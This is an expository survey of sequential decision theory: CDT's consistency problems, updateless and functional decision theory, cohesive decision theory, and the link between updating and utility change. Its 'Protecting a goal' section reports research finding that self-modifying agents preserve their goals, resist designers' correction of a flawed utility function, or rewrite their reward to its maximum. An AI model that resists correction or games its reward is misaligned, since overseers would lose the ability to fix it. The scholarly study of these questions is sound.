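Ahmed uses this against the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That argument relies on the principle that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would have turned out better. He thinks that whatever supports the principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences, where CDT violates it. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces the problem to how CDT treats evidence. While the agent is deciding, CDT ignores what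 an act would reveal about things the act doesn't cause. After the act, the agent uses that information in its next decision.

Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, answers that an agent directly controls only the options now before it. It controls a sequence indirectly, by making each choice in turn, so the sequence should be judged by those choices. Wolfgang Schwarz replies similarly in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), comparing the agent at two times to two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does as well as they can by defecting, and neither can be criticized because both would have been better off if both had cooperated. At the time of the bet, the agent can't go back and take a different number of boxes.

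This is a good answer to the charge that CDT violates its own principle, since "do the best you can now" is not a rule about sequences of choices. But Schwarz grants that a puzzle remains. The two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want different things, whereas the agent wants the same total at both times and learns nothing surprising in between.

### Newcomb Insurance With A Coin

We can tell which requirement of consistency fails only if CDT endorses some plan, and in Ahmed's original case it endorses none. An agent that settles on any of the four plans will see that another would pay more, given the prediction its choice indicates. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz therefore lets the agent toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees the agent's choices, including a choice to toss, but can't foresee how the coin will land.

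An option is stable if no alternative has a higher causal expected utility once the agent supposes that it will choose that option. Among the six plans, only tossing the coin and betting "wrong" is stable. An agent that settles on this plan thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Given those probabilities, the plan is worth $75 and no other plan is worth more. By contrast, an agent that settles on taking one box and betting "right" is sure the predictor expected one box. The agent expects $125 but sees that taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would bring $175.

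Now suppose the agent makes the two choices separately. If it decides on one box, it knows it will later bet "right", for a total of $125. Taking both boxes would give it only $25, because it would still bet "right" and would lose. So taking one box is stable after all. Taking both is also stable, at $25, and so is tossing the coin and then betting "wrong", at $75.

CDT needs a further rule to choose among stable options. Permissive CDT allows any of them. Best-equilibrium CDT, which Schwarz favours, requires the stable option with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it. His agent takes one box and bets "right", although the only plan it could rationally have chosen as a whole was to toss the coin and bet "wrong". It also does better this way, expecting $125 instead of $75. Schwarz explains that an agent with control over both choices can't rationally settle on one box,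 so the predictor is less likely to have filled the box for it. An agent offered the power to bind its later bet should not use it.

Three requirements that philosophers might call dynamic consistency come apart here:

| Requirement | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| If a plan is rational to choose as a whole, the agent can carry it out by choosing rationally at each step | Met, apart from some unusual cases | Violated in Newcomb Insurance With A Coin |
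| If a plan is rational to choose, the rest of it is still rational to choose once the agent has begun it | Met | Violated in Two Buttons |
| If a plan maximises expected utility, each of its acts does so when its time comes | Violated | Violated |

Schwarz rejects the requirement in the last row. Under CDT, a plan can have the highest expected utility just because the agent doesn't expect to follow it. For example, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" looks best to an agent that is confident it will take one box. If it then takes both, it will think the predictor foresaw this, and the bet will look bad.

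According to Schwarz, the requirement in the middle row is the most popular in the literature. In his counterexample, Two Buttons, a predictor foresees which of two buttons the agent will press. If the predictor expected the agent to press only the first, pressing neither pays $15 and anything else pays $12. If the predictor expected anything else, pressing both pays $10 and anything else pays nothing. Pressing both is the only stable plan, since an agent that planned to press only the first would do better by pressing neither. Once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer get the $15. Stopping there is now stable and pays $12, more than the $10 from pressing both, so best-equilibrium CDT tells the agent to stop instead of following its plan.

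Schwarz proves that permissive CDT meets this requirement. His proof for the requirement in the top row needs additional assumptions, mainly that the agent knows what it would choose after each act now open to it. That may be false when two later options are equally good.

These results do not make permissive CDT consistent about Omega. They cover only sequences in which no relevant information arrives between choices, which excludes seeing the coin. They also treat a plan as a list of acts. A payment next week doesn't affect a scan today, so CDT would not endorse a plan that consists of paying Omega, even before the scan. Signing a contract to pay is different because Omega can detect the signature. An agent following permissive CDT can therefore satisfy both requirements that the theory meets and still want to bind itself before the scan.

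### Sure losses

Ahmed argues that in a second case, Psycho Insurance, a CDT agent can lose money whatever the predictor did. Pressing a button costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to press it, and pays $1 otherwise. The agent may then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Ahmed assumes that the agent will take this bet. If it thinks the predictor probably expected it to press, pressing has the higher causal expected utility. It therefore presses, bets, and loses $0.50 under either prediction.

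Schwarz replies in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the agent should revise its opinion of the prediction as it deliberates. As it becomes convinced that it won't press, it also becomes convinced that the predictor expected this. Not pressing and then betting is stable and brings $0.50, the best available result, so best-equilibrium CDT recommends it. Permissive CDT may also allow pressing, and with it the sure loss. Schwarz is unsure even of that, because an agent that irrationally failed to press might no longer trust the prediction enough to bet. If the loss does occur, defenders of CDT have an awkward choice, because the version that allows it meets more of the consistency requirements.

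*Escaping the Cycle* (Gallow) gives a case that is harder to answer. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. The predictor puts nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and a $100 charge in the one after that. Suppose the agent has picked A and thinks the probability of keeping it is x. Keeping A is then worth 100x − 100 dollars, and swapping is worth 100x − 60. Swapping is $40 better for every x, so a CDT agent pays $60 for a box that, if the predictor is perfect, turns out to be empty. It could have saved the $60 by taking that box to begin with. An EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

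Gallow, who defends a form of CDT, calls this a tragedy of the commons within one person, because each choice is rational but together they lead to ruin. Schwarz doubts the comparison in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He argues that people who care only about the common total can't produce such a tragedy, and that the agent wants the same total at both stages. He thinks the set-up favours EDT agents, because their first box is empty, while a CDT agent's contains a bill for $100. In discussion with Gallow, he conceded that CDT appears to violate a broader version of the middle requirement, which also covers plans an agent might carry out because it could not decide.

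EDT can also do worse than a causal theory in a sequence of moves. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which a player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the player's policy then guesses how the coin landed. On heads, "Up" pays 400 if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if it guesses right, and "Down" pays nothing. If a player would say "Up" either way, the announcement reveals nothing, so the demon guesses at random and the player averages 220 on heads and 34 on tails. But an EDT player who sees tails says "Down", because they can expect 44 from it. The announcement then reveals how the coin landed, which cuts the payoff on heads to 40. The EDT player averages 42, against 127 for always saying "Up". As in Counterfactual Mugging, the payoff on heads depends on what the player would do on tails, and an EDT player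 asked before the toss would choose "Up" for both.

Gallow's version of CDT does recommend "Up" on tails, but not because of what the player would gain on heads. Weatherson points out that it would give the same advice if the 400 were only 50, and then the EDT player would do better. He concludes that defenders of EDT can't use average winnings as an argument against CDT.

*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that every decision theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates faces a charge of dynamic inconsistency similar to those against CDT and EDT, given the assumptions about belief on which those charges depend.

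## The updateless rule: choosing a policy by its expected value from the prior

Under the rule Wei Dai proposed in August 2009, known as UDT 1.0, an agent that sees tails still pays Omega because it scores "pay" and "refuse" by their expected value across both branches, using the branches' probabilities from before the toss. In February 2010 Dai amended the rule so that the agent compares whole policies instead of single actions. This version is known as UDT 1.1.

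### Worlds as programs

*Towards a New Decision Theory* models the agent as a computer program, S. Its input, X, is a string containing all its memories and everything it has sensed, and its output, Y, is its decision. The possible worlds are also programs, and a world contains the agent if its program runs S and uses the output. S has preferences about how each world program should run. If its preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, a probability for each program and a utility for each way of running it are enough to represent them.

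If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. The choice also determines the output of any other routine whose answers must match S's in whole or in part. For example, a world might contain a differently written routine that always gives the same answers as S, or one that gives only the first binary digit of S's answer. Dai calls the effects through such routines the logical consequences of the choice. They include an accurate prediction by Omega, even one made before the agent decided.

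The agent then decides in four steps:

1. Take the input X and list the outputs it could return.
2. For each output Y, estimate how all the world programs would run if S returned Y on X.
3. Average the utilities of those runs, using the fixed weights on the worlds.
4. Return the output with the highest average.

For the second step, Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies probabilities for mathematical facts that S can't work out for certain. He does not say how it would work.

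S doesn't update its probabilities in any of these steps. It uses the observation X only to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing. Worlds that never call S with X, and don't depend in any other way on what S returns for X, add the same amount to the average whatever Y is. S can therefore ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero and raising the others. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, LessWrong user cousin_it (2010) describes the weights on the worlds as "unchanging" since the beginning of time.

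### Counterfactual Mugging as a program

Dai's first example is a world program for Counterfactual Mugging in which the agent starts with $100. In his version Omega asks for money on heads, so the table swaps heads and tails.

| Coin | What the program does | Balance if S answers "pay" to "tails" | Balance if S answers "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Runs S on the input "tails" and takes $100 if the answer is "pay" | $0 | $100 |
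| Heads | Runs Omega's prediction of S on "tails" and adds $10,000 if it is "pay" | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | | $5,050 | $100 |

With a perfect predictor, the averages differ by $4,950, as in the original calculation. Dai does not write out Omega's prediction routine, which S has to analyze to estimate how much more likely it is to output "pay" if S itself returns "pay". He says only that this difference in probability must be large enough, which at these stakes means more than one percentage point.

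S pays even when S is certain that the coin landed tails. The heads run may never call S with the input "tails", but it contains a prediction of what S would return for that input. The result of the heads run therefore depends on S's choice, and the $10,000 stays in the sum with a weight of one half.

### From the best action to the best policy

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions of the rule. Let E be a complete account of how every world program runs, and U(E) its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X. On receiving X, UDT 1.0 returns the output Y with the highest value of

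Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

With o for the observation and a for the action, we can set this beside EDT:

- EDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | A = a, O = o]
- UDT 1.0: choose the a with the highest E[U | S(o) = a]

EDT conditions on the agent's act, A, and its observation, O. UDT 1.0 conditions on the fact that the program S returns a when its input is o. Even if an agent ignored the coin, conditioning on its act of paying would reveal tails. But S can return "pay" on the input "tails" whichever way the coin landed, so conditioning on that fact leaves the probability of heads at one half.

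UDT 1.0 has a weakness when several inputs call for decisions. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. The agent is choosing its answer for one side of the coin and has to guess its answer for the other. Let q be the probability that the other answer is $20, and suppose the agent thinks its present choice has no bearing on q. Since the answers either match in both branches or in neither, the two options are worth:

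- choose $20: 20q
- choose $10: 10(1 − q)

If q is below one third, the agent takes $10. By the same reasoning, it also takes $10 if the coin lands the other way, which confirms its low estimate of q. Each choice is the best response to the other, but the agent gets $10 in each branch when it could have gotten $20.

UDT 1.1 compares all four policies before looking at the coin:

| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Value by the prior |
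|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |

It picks the policy in the first row and gives that policy's answer for the side it sees. In general, UDT 1.1 finds

π* = the policy π with the highest E[U | S = π],

and then does π*(o). The condition S = π means that the program's answers to all inputs are the ones π prescribes. As McAllister points out, the search for π* uses no input. The agent could do it once, store the result and look up its action whenever it observes something.

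UDT 1.0 would also get the $20 if it assumed that its two answers had to match, but that assumption fails in the example Dai used in 2010. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. A copy that expects the other to choose as it does expects $0 from either choice. The copies would succeed if, for instance, copy 1 were sure that copy 2 would choose B and copy 2 were sure that copy 1 would choose A, but whoever gave them those beliefs would already have solved the problem. UDT 1.1 finds two winning policies, "A if 1, B if 2" and the reverse. These tie, but both copies run the same search without using their numbers, so they break the tie in the same way.

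In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent makes a decision only after the input "tails", so both versions of UDT pay. When there are more possible inputs, UDT 1.1's correction requires comparing many more policies. After twenty yes-or-no observations, an agent could have seen any of 1,048,576 sequences. If it must then choose between two actions, it has 2^1,048,576 policies to compare. UDT 1.1 therefore defines a best policy but doesn't provide a practical way to find one.

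### What the agent maximises

An agent that follows UDT 1.1 carries out the prior-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected value across the branches at their prior probabilities. The choice this policy requires may be worse than another in the branch the agent is in. With Dai's starting balance, an agent that pays after seeing tails ends up with nothing, while one that refuses keeps its $100. The paying agent can work this out before it pays.

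The updateless agent is also not mistaken about how the coin landed. Suppose a stranger offers it an even-odds bet on heads after it sees tails. A policy of accepting this bet after seeing tails loses money if the coin lands tails and gains nothing if it lands heads, so the agent declines, as any agent that had updated would. It considers heads when responding to Omega's request only because the payoff on heads depends on its answer.

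The agent ranks policies by the same probabilities before and after the toss, so it never wishes in advance that it would choose differently later. It would pay nothing for a contract binding it to pay Omega, whether before or after the scan. It would also pay nothing to avoid hearing how the coin landed, whereas an EDT agent facing a perfect Omega would pay almost $4,950. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in favour of their updateless theory. They find it alarming that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, and think a rational agent should be able to disregard information it would do better without. The argument applies only when the agent can ignore the information without penalty. If a predictor fined everybody who looked at the coin, an updateless agent would have a reason not to look.

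### Why an updateless agent still responds to evidence

Despite the name, an updateless agent can act differently depending on what it sees, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and somebody draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, S states a probability x that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ x if the ball is red and log₂(1 − x) if it is white. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. The world program runs once for each of the 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out, with equal weight on each run.

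Suppose the first ball is red, so that S receives the history "red" as its input. The orders that begin with white never call S with that input and don't depend on its answer, so S can ignore them. That leaves 1,814,400 orders. The second ball is red in 806,400 of them and white in 1,008,000, so S chooses the x that maximises

806,400 × log₂ x + 1,008,000 × log₂(1 − x).

S's answer is 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. Bayes' rule gives the same probability because four of the nine remaining balls are red, but S reached it without changing the weight of any order.

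In Dai's sample run, S's stated probability falls to 1/4 when one red ball remains among four, and to 0 when no red balls remain. An agent that answers this way scores about −7.98 regardless of the order in which the balls are drawn, while one that always answers 1/2 scores −10. The best policy is chosen in advance, but it prescribes different answers for different histories. Updateless and updateful agents behave alike here because an answer given after one history doesn't affect the score after any history incompatible with the first.

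### How much depends on the prior

The agent's answer to Omega can change if other predictors might have come instead. If the visitor might have been No-mega, the rival that rewards people who would have refused Omega, paying is best by the prior only while p, the probability of meeting the rival, is below about 33%. (The original comment thread gives 9/29, about 31%, because it treats Omega's $100 as a tenth of the prize.)

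When Omega asks for the money, the agent knows that it isn't facing the rival. An agent that updated would set p to zero, but UDT keeps the prior value. If p was 20%, paying is worth 0.8 × $4,950 = $3,960 and refusing is worth 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000, so the agent pays. If p was 40%, the figures are $2,970 and $4,000, so the agent refuses Omega because of money the rival would have paid in a branch that didn't happen.

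This weakens one reply to the No-mega objection, which is that once Omega has appeared, the rival almost certainly doesn't exist. That reply relies on updating. A defender of paying has to argue instead that Omega was more than about twice as likely as the rival to begin with. Only the ratio matters, even if both were extremely unlikely. Two agents with different priors could meet the same Omega, agree on everything that had happened and still give different answers, and meeting Omega would not correct whichever prior was less sensible.

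UDT leaves the choice of prior open. cousin_it remarked that UDT can run on any prior, and that Dai's worked examples use small ones made for the problem. The most general version in that discussion uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs can produce. Nesov replied that a universal prior like this was wrong for most preferences, including human ones. Another commenter noted that nobody can compute these weights. Giving heads and tails equal weight would then express our ignorance of the weights rather than knowledge that they are equal. Dai wanted the default set of worlds to be broader still and include every mathematical structure.

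A broad prior is useful because the agent can plan only for situations that its prior includes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes UDT as an elegant solution that makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Its example is a card game equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging. If Alice always shows low cards, refusing to show a card reveals that it is high. An updateless player can keep a high card secret by hiding low cards too, but she needs a policy that covers both.

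The prior must also leave out certain facts. For example, an agent whose prior already included the coin's result would refuse to pay, even under UDT 1.1. Choosing a prior therefore includes choosing how early to fix it.

### Cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) proposed a closely related rule in academic philosophy, cohesive decision theory. It says that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act at the start, had they been able to. He offered it as part of an argument about whether the inability to bind oneself excuses a decision theory's bad results. The rule does not depend on that argument, and he examines it in a long footnote.

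Meacham's agent chooses among comprehensive strategies. Such a strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, its current utilities and the acts available. Let c₀ be the agent's initial probabilities and u₀ its initial utilities. The value of a strategy s is

Σ_w c₀(w : s) × u₀(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds. The expression c₀(w : s) has a causal and an evidential reading. It can stand for the probability that w would come about if the agent followed s, or for the probability of w conditional on the agent's following s.

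The agent's current probabilities don't affect which strategy is best, but they are among the strategy's inputs. Meacham points out that what the agent has learned therefore still affects what it does, as in Dai's urn. The agent also needs no willpower or earlier plan. Like UDT, the theory applies to someone who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed.

The formula uses the agent's first utilities as well as its first probabilities. An agent that once cared about money and no longer does would go on acting for the sake of money. Meacham's second version replaces the initial utilities with current ones. It also allows for an agent that isn't sure what its initial probabilities were, by averaging over the possibilities:

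Σᵢ c(cᵢ) × Σ_w cᵢ(w : s) × u(w).

Here c and u are the agent's current probabilities and utilities, and c(cᵢ) is its current probability that cᵢ was its starting point.

Meacham also considers which probabilities should count as "initial". The ones a person first held seem arbitrary. He prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Another suggestion is to use the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Ur-priors make the verdict depend less on the agent's personal history, but philosophers disagree about whether there is only one rational set of them. If there are many, the No-mega calculation can give opposite verdicts for equally rational agents.

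Some readers asked Meacham why anyone should do what seems reasonable by their initial probabilities instead of their current ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends. If it means what cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by its current probabilities. This answers the objection as worded but gives no positive reason to pay Omega. For that, Meacham relies on how well the theory's recommendations match our intuitions across cases.

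An example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius supports the updateless rule. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent told that it will win would rather win $2 than $1, and one told that it will lose would rather lose $1 than $2, so it bets on the Red Sox either way. It expects to lose $7 over the series. An EDT agent that chose its strategy using its initial probabilities would bet on the Yankees whatever the predictor said, and would expect to gain $7.

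Cohesive decision theory gives less attractive verdicts in other cases. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. It scores a strategy by how good it would be to follow it, without accounting for the chance that she won't. UDT 1.1 also assumes that the agent will follow the chosen policy. This is easier to defend for a program whose later outputs come from the same search than for a person who may give in to temptation.

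### Functional decision theory and the kinds of dependence

An agent that ignores the coin still needs an account of how its policy is related to Omega's prediction. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish three updateless theories by the account each gives. R stands for the agent's rule, and "do" marks an intervention, as before. The last column shows what each theory recommends in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of the agent.

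| Theory | Value of policy π | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| R = π] | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(R = π)], counting causal effects only | Defect |
| Functional decision theory | E[U \| do(R = π)], counting logical effects too | Cooperate |

All three pay Omega if the agent's rule is in place before the scan and the scan detects it. They can disagree if Omega bases its prediction on something older than the rule, such as the agent's DNA. In that case, an agent using updateless CDT would refuse to pay, while one using updateless EDT would pay if it considered its choice of rule good evidence about its genes.

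The same difference appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, where the agent has no observation to ignore. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability p, an agent that counts only causal effects values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. An agent that treats both choices as outputs of one algorithm compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

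Soares and Fallenstein regard UDT as combining the choice of a policy with the idea that this choice fixes the output of an algorithm wherever it runs. Their Retro Blackmail problem shows why they think choosing a policy is not enough. It changes their earlier story of the researcher with a computer virus, in which a trading system can pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. This time the researcher predicts whether the system will pay from a copy of its original source code, which nothing the system does later can causally affect. Updateless CDT therefore treats the chance of blackmail as fixed and recommends paying once the virus is out. The system might even spend $49 million to prevent a modification that would make it refuse. An agent that considered the logical link between its decision and the copy's would see that the two must match, and would refuse.

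Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory (FDT) around this kind of link, which they call subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a mere coincidence, and choosing a green one here would not change the colour of the other. FDT counts a predictor's model of the agent as being like the second calculator's answer. For an observation x, the theory recommends the action a with the highest value of

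E[U | do(F(x) = a)],

where F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function on the input x. CDT would intervene on the physical act and condition on x. FDT uses x only to pick out which output to vary. In the coin case, setting F(tails) to "pay" changes both the agent's act on tails and Omega's prediction, so paying is worth $4,950.

As written, this formula chooses an action for one input, as UDT 1.0 does, so it can fail in the $10 or $20 game for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies, but they use the simpler one because the difference doesn't affect the problems in their paper.

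FDT and evidential theories are hardest to reconcile in the smoking lesion problem, which imagines that smoking does not cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Standard EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. FDT recommends smoking because the lesion doesn't work by modelling the agent's decision. MacDermott and colleagues report that Dai meant UDT to be evidential, with the evidence concerning the output of an algorithm. They prefer to group UDT with FDT because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the lesion. They add that the disagreement arises only in problems that philosophers suspect are poorly defined, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

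### Reasoning about one's own output

Both UDT and FDT require the agent to consider outputs it will not produce. If S is a deterministic program that returns "pay" on "tails", then "S returns 'refuse' on 'tails'" is mathematically false, like "6288 + 1048 = 7000". Ordinary conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. In Dai's UDT, the agent's "mathematical intuition" has to supply an answer, while McAllister treats M as an input that the user of the rule must specify.

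Yudkowsky and Soares avoid conditioning on such statements by assuming that the agent already has a graph of what depends on each output. They wrote that how to construct this graph from observation and experiment was perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They considered the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. MacDermott and colleagues are less reassured, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what it needs to know. Updateless EDT avoids this problem if the agent is uncertain which rule it follows, because the agent can then learn from records of how similar agents fared.

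The Agent Simulates Predictor problem shows that the gap can cost money. An agent faces Newcomb's problem with much more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out the prediction by simulating the predictor. Once the agent knows the prediction as a mathematical fact, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can foresee this without fully simulating the agent, and leaves the opaque box empty. According to cousin_it, the versions of UDT formalised by 2010 failed here because they included no concept of when to stop thinking. Dai returned to the discussion thirteen years later and judged the problem still open. He explained that UDT 1.1 ignores the agent's observations when ranking policies but still updates on the agent's calculations.

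## How updating resembles a change of utility function, and where it differs

Soto attributes the agent's reversal to a change in what it cares about. Before the toss, the agent doesn't know which branch it will end up in, so it cares about both. Once it has seen tails, it stops caring about the heads branch. Soto considers this much like a change in the agent's utility function, which would also put its earlier and later selves in conflict.

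To make the comparison exact, write the value of an action a as

w_H × u_H(a) + w_T × u_T(a),

where u_H(a) and u_T(a) are the utilities that a yields on heads and on tails, and w_H and w_T are the weights the agent gives the two branches. For paying, the utilities are 10,000 and −100. The weights are (1/2, 1/2) before the toss, which makes paying worth $4,950, and (0, 1) after tails, which makes it worth −$100. Updating changes the weights and leaves the utilities alone.

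A second agent could arrive at −$100 by the other route. Suppose it goes on weighting the branches equally, but money on heads becomes worthless to it and money on tails becomes twice as valuable. Paying is then worth

0.5 × (0 × 10,000) + 0.5 × (2 × −100) = −100.

Only the product of weight and utility enters the sum, so the two agents rank every option in the same way.

One can redescribe any update as a change of utility function. If an observation o changes the probability of a state s from P(s) to P(s | o), one can instead keep the old probability and multiply every utility in that state by P(s | o) / P(s). In the earlier example with two urns, a red ball raises the probability of urn A from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers that of urn B from 1/2 to 1/4. The factor is therefore 1.5 for urn A and 0.5 for urn B, and the bet on urn A is worth 0.5 × 1.5 × $100 − 0.5 × 0.5 × $120 = $45, as before.

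An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell whether its beliefs or its utility function changed. Paying the agent for accurate predictions wouldn't settle the question, because an agent that cares only about its winnings on tails will predict tails with complete confidence.

### Why the utilities must be able to vary

The second agent values a dollar at nothing on heads and at double its usual value on tails. If we assume instead that a dollar is worth the same in every state, we can infer an agent's probabilities from its choices. An agent that is indifferent between $1 on heads and $1 on tails must then think heads and tails equally likely.

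That assumption is often reasonable, but Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives hyperinflation as a case where it fails. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $1 if there is no hyperinflation and $36 if there is. They might give hyperinflation a probability of 10% and expect a dollar to keep a quarter of its value then, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 36 × 0.25. Or they might give it a probability of 1/37, about 2.7%, and expect a dollar to keep all its value.

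Matolcsi proposes betting for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the event, such as a new happy planet too far away for anything on Earth to affect. This prize separates the two explanations in the hyperinflation case. It can't separate them for Omega's coin if the agent has stopped caring about everything that happens on heads, because the agent then wouldn't value a happy planet on heads either. Matolcsi finds that even this prize fails for some abstract questions. For instance, someone betting on how many alien civilisations exist might think one more happy planet matters less in a universe already full of life.

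In Counterfactual Mugging, we know from the story that only the agent's probabilities changed. The question is whether acting as if its preferences had changed gives the agent the same reasons for concern as a real change would.

Some changes of preference can't result from updating. An update multiplies all the utilities within a branch by the same factor, so it can't reverse the order of two outcomes in a branch that still has positive weight. An agent that came to prefer losing $100 on tails to keeping it would therefore have changed its goals.

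### Impatience

Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience, produces a reversal of this kind. In a simple version, an agent values a reward at its amount divided by the number of weeks until it arrives:

| Choice | Smaller reward | Larger reward | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in 1 week or $190 in 2 weeks | 100 / 1 = 100 | 190 / 2 = 95 | $100 |
| $100 in 52 weeks or $190 in 53 weeks | 100 / 52 ≈ 1.92 | 190 / 53 ≈ 3.58 | $190 |

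After 51 weeks, the choice in the second row becomes the choice in the first. The agent plans at first to wait for the $190, but changes its mind when the $100 is about eight days away. If it foresees this, it will give up as much as $88 of the $190 at the start to commit itself to waiting, because it still slightly prefers $102 in week 53 to $100 in week 52.

The EDT agent facing Omega will also pay to lock in a later choice, but its reversal has a different cause. The impatient agent's ranking can change just because time passes, even if it learns nothing. Both of its rewards are also in the same branch, so a shift of weight between branches can't explain the change. Even after a year, an EDT agent that hasn't heard how the coin landed will still favour paying.

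Discounting by a fixed proportion per week avoids the problem. If each week of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the later $190 is worth 1.9 × 0.9 = 1.71 times as much as the earlier $100, however far away both are. Changing the discount rule does not prevent the reversal in the case of Omega's coin, because an agent that does not discount at all still reverses its preference there.

### Protecting a goal

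An agent that can rewrite itself could even change its utility function. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved formal versions of this argument. In their model, each action affects the world and can also set the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step.

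They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's way of valuing actions does two things. It must anticipate how a modification would affect the agent's later behaviour, and it must judge the resulting future by the agent's current utility function. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Does it anticipate its modified behaviour? | Attitude to self-modification |
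|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | It may or may not | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The current one | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | Yes | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum value whatever happens. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement because the new function gives every future the maximum value. A realistic agent leaves its function alone because it sees that its later self would have no reason to win at chess. An ignorant agent gives a plan the same value with or without the replacement, so it might make the change by accident.

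The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. If a new policy would act badly by the original utility function after some possible observation, adopting it lowers the expected value of the present action, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. This guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, and its value depends on how good the original goal is. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function.

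Learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A policy already specifies an action after each possible history, so an agent whose behaviour changes as evidence comes in may be following the same policy throughout. It can protect its utility function while updating its beliefs at every step.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines more generally when agents maintain their properties over time. Earlier work required agents to prove that their actions met certain criteria, which caused difficulties because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far a system can trust its own proofs. The paper instead studies agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

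### Why an agent usually welcomes its own updates

In the urn example, an agent should treat updating and a change of goals very differently. Judged by its present goals, it should pay up to $22.50 to see the ball before betting. But suppose its later self will see the ball and want to lose money. That self will decline after red and bet after blue, losing $32.50 on average. The agent should therefore pay up to $55 to prevent the change of goals, which is the $22.50 it would otherwise gain plus the $32.50 it would lose.

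Yet the update does redistribute the agent's concern. After a red ball, it acts as if urn A matters 1.5 times as much as before and urn B half as much. After a blue ball, the factors are reversed. Averaged over the two colours, each urn keeps a factor of one, and the same is true for any observation:

Σₒ P(o) × P(s | o) / P(s) = 1.

After a fair coin toss, an agent that sees heads doubles the weight it gave to the heads branch and gives the tails branch none, and vice versa if it sees tails. Each later self therefore considers only outcomes in its own branch. This serves the earlier agent's purposes as long as neither self can affect the other's branch.

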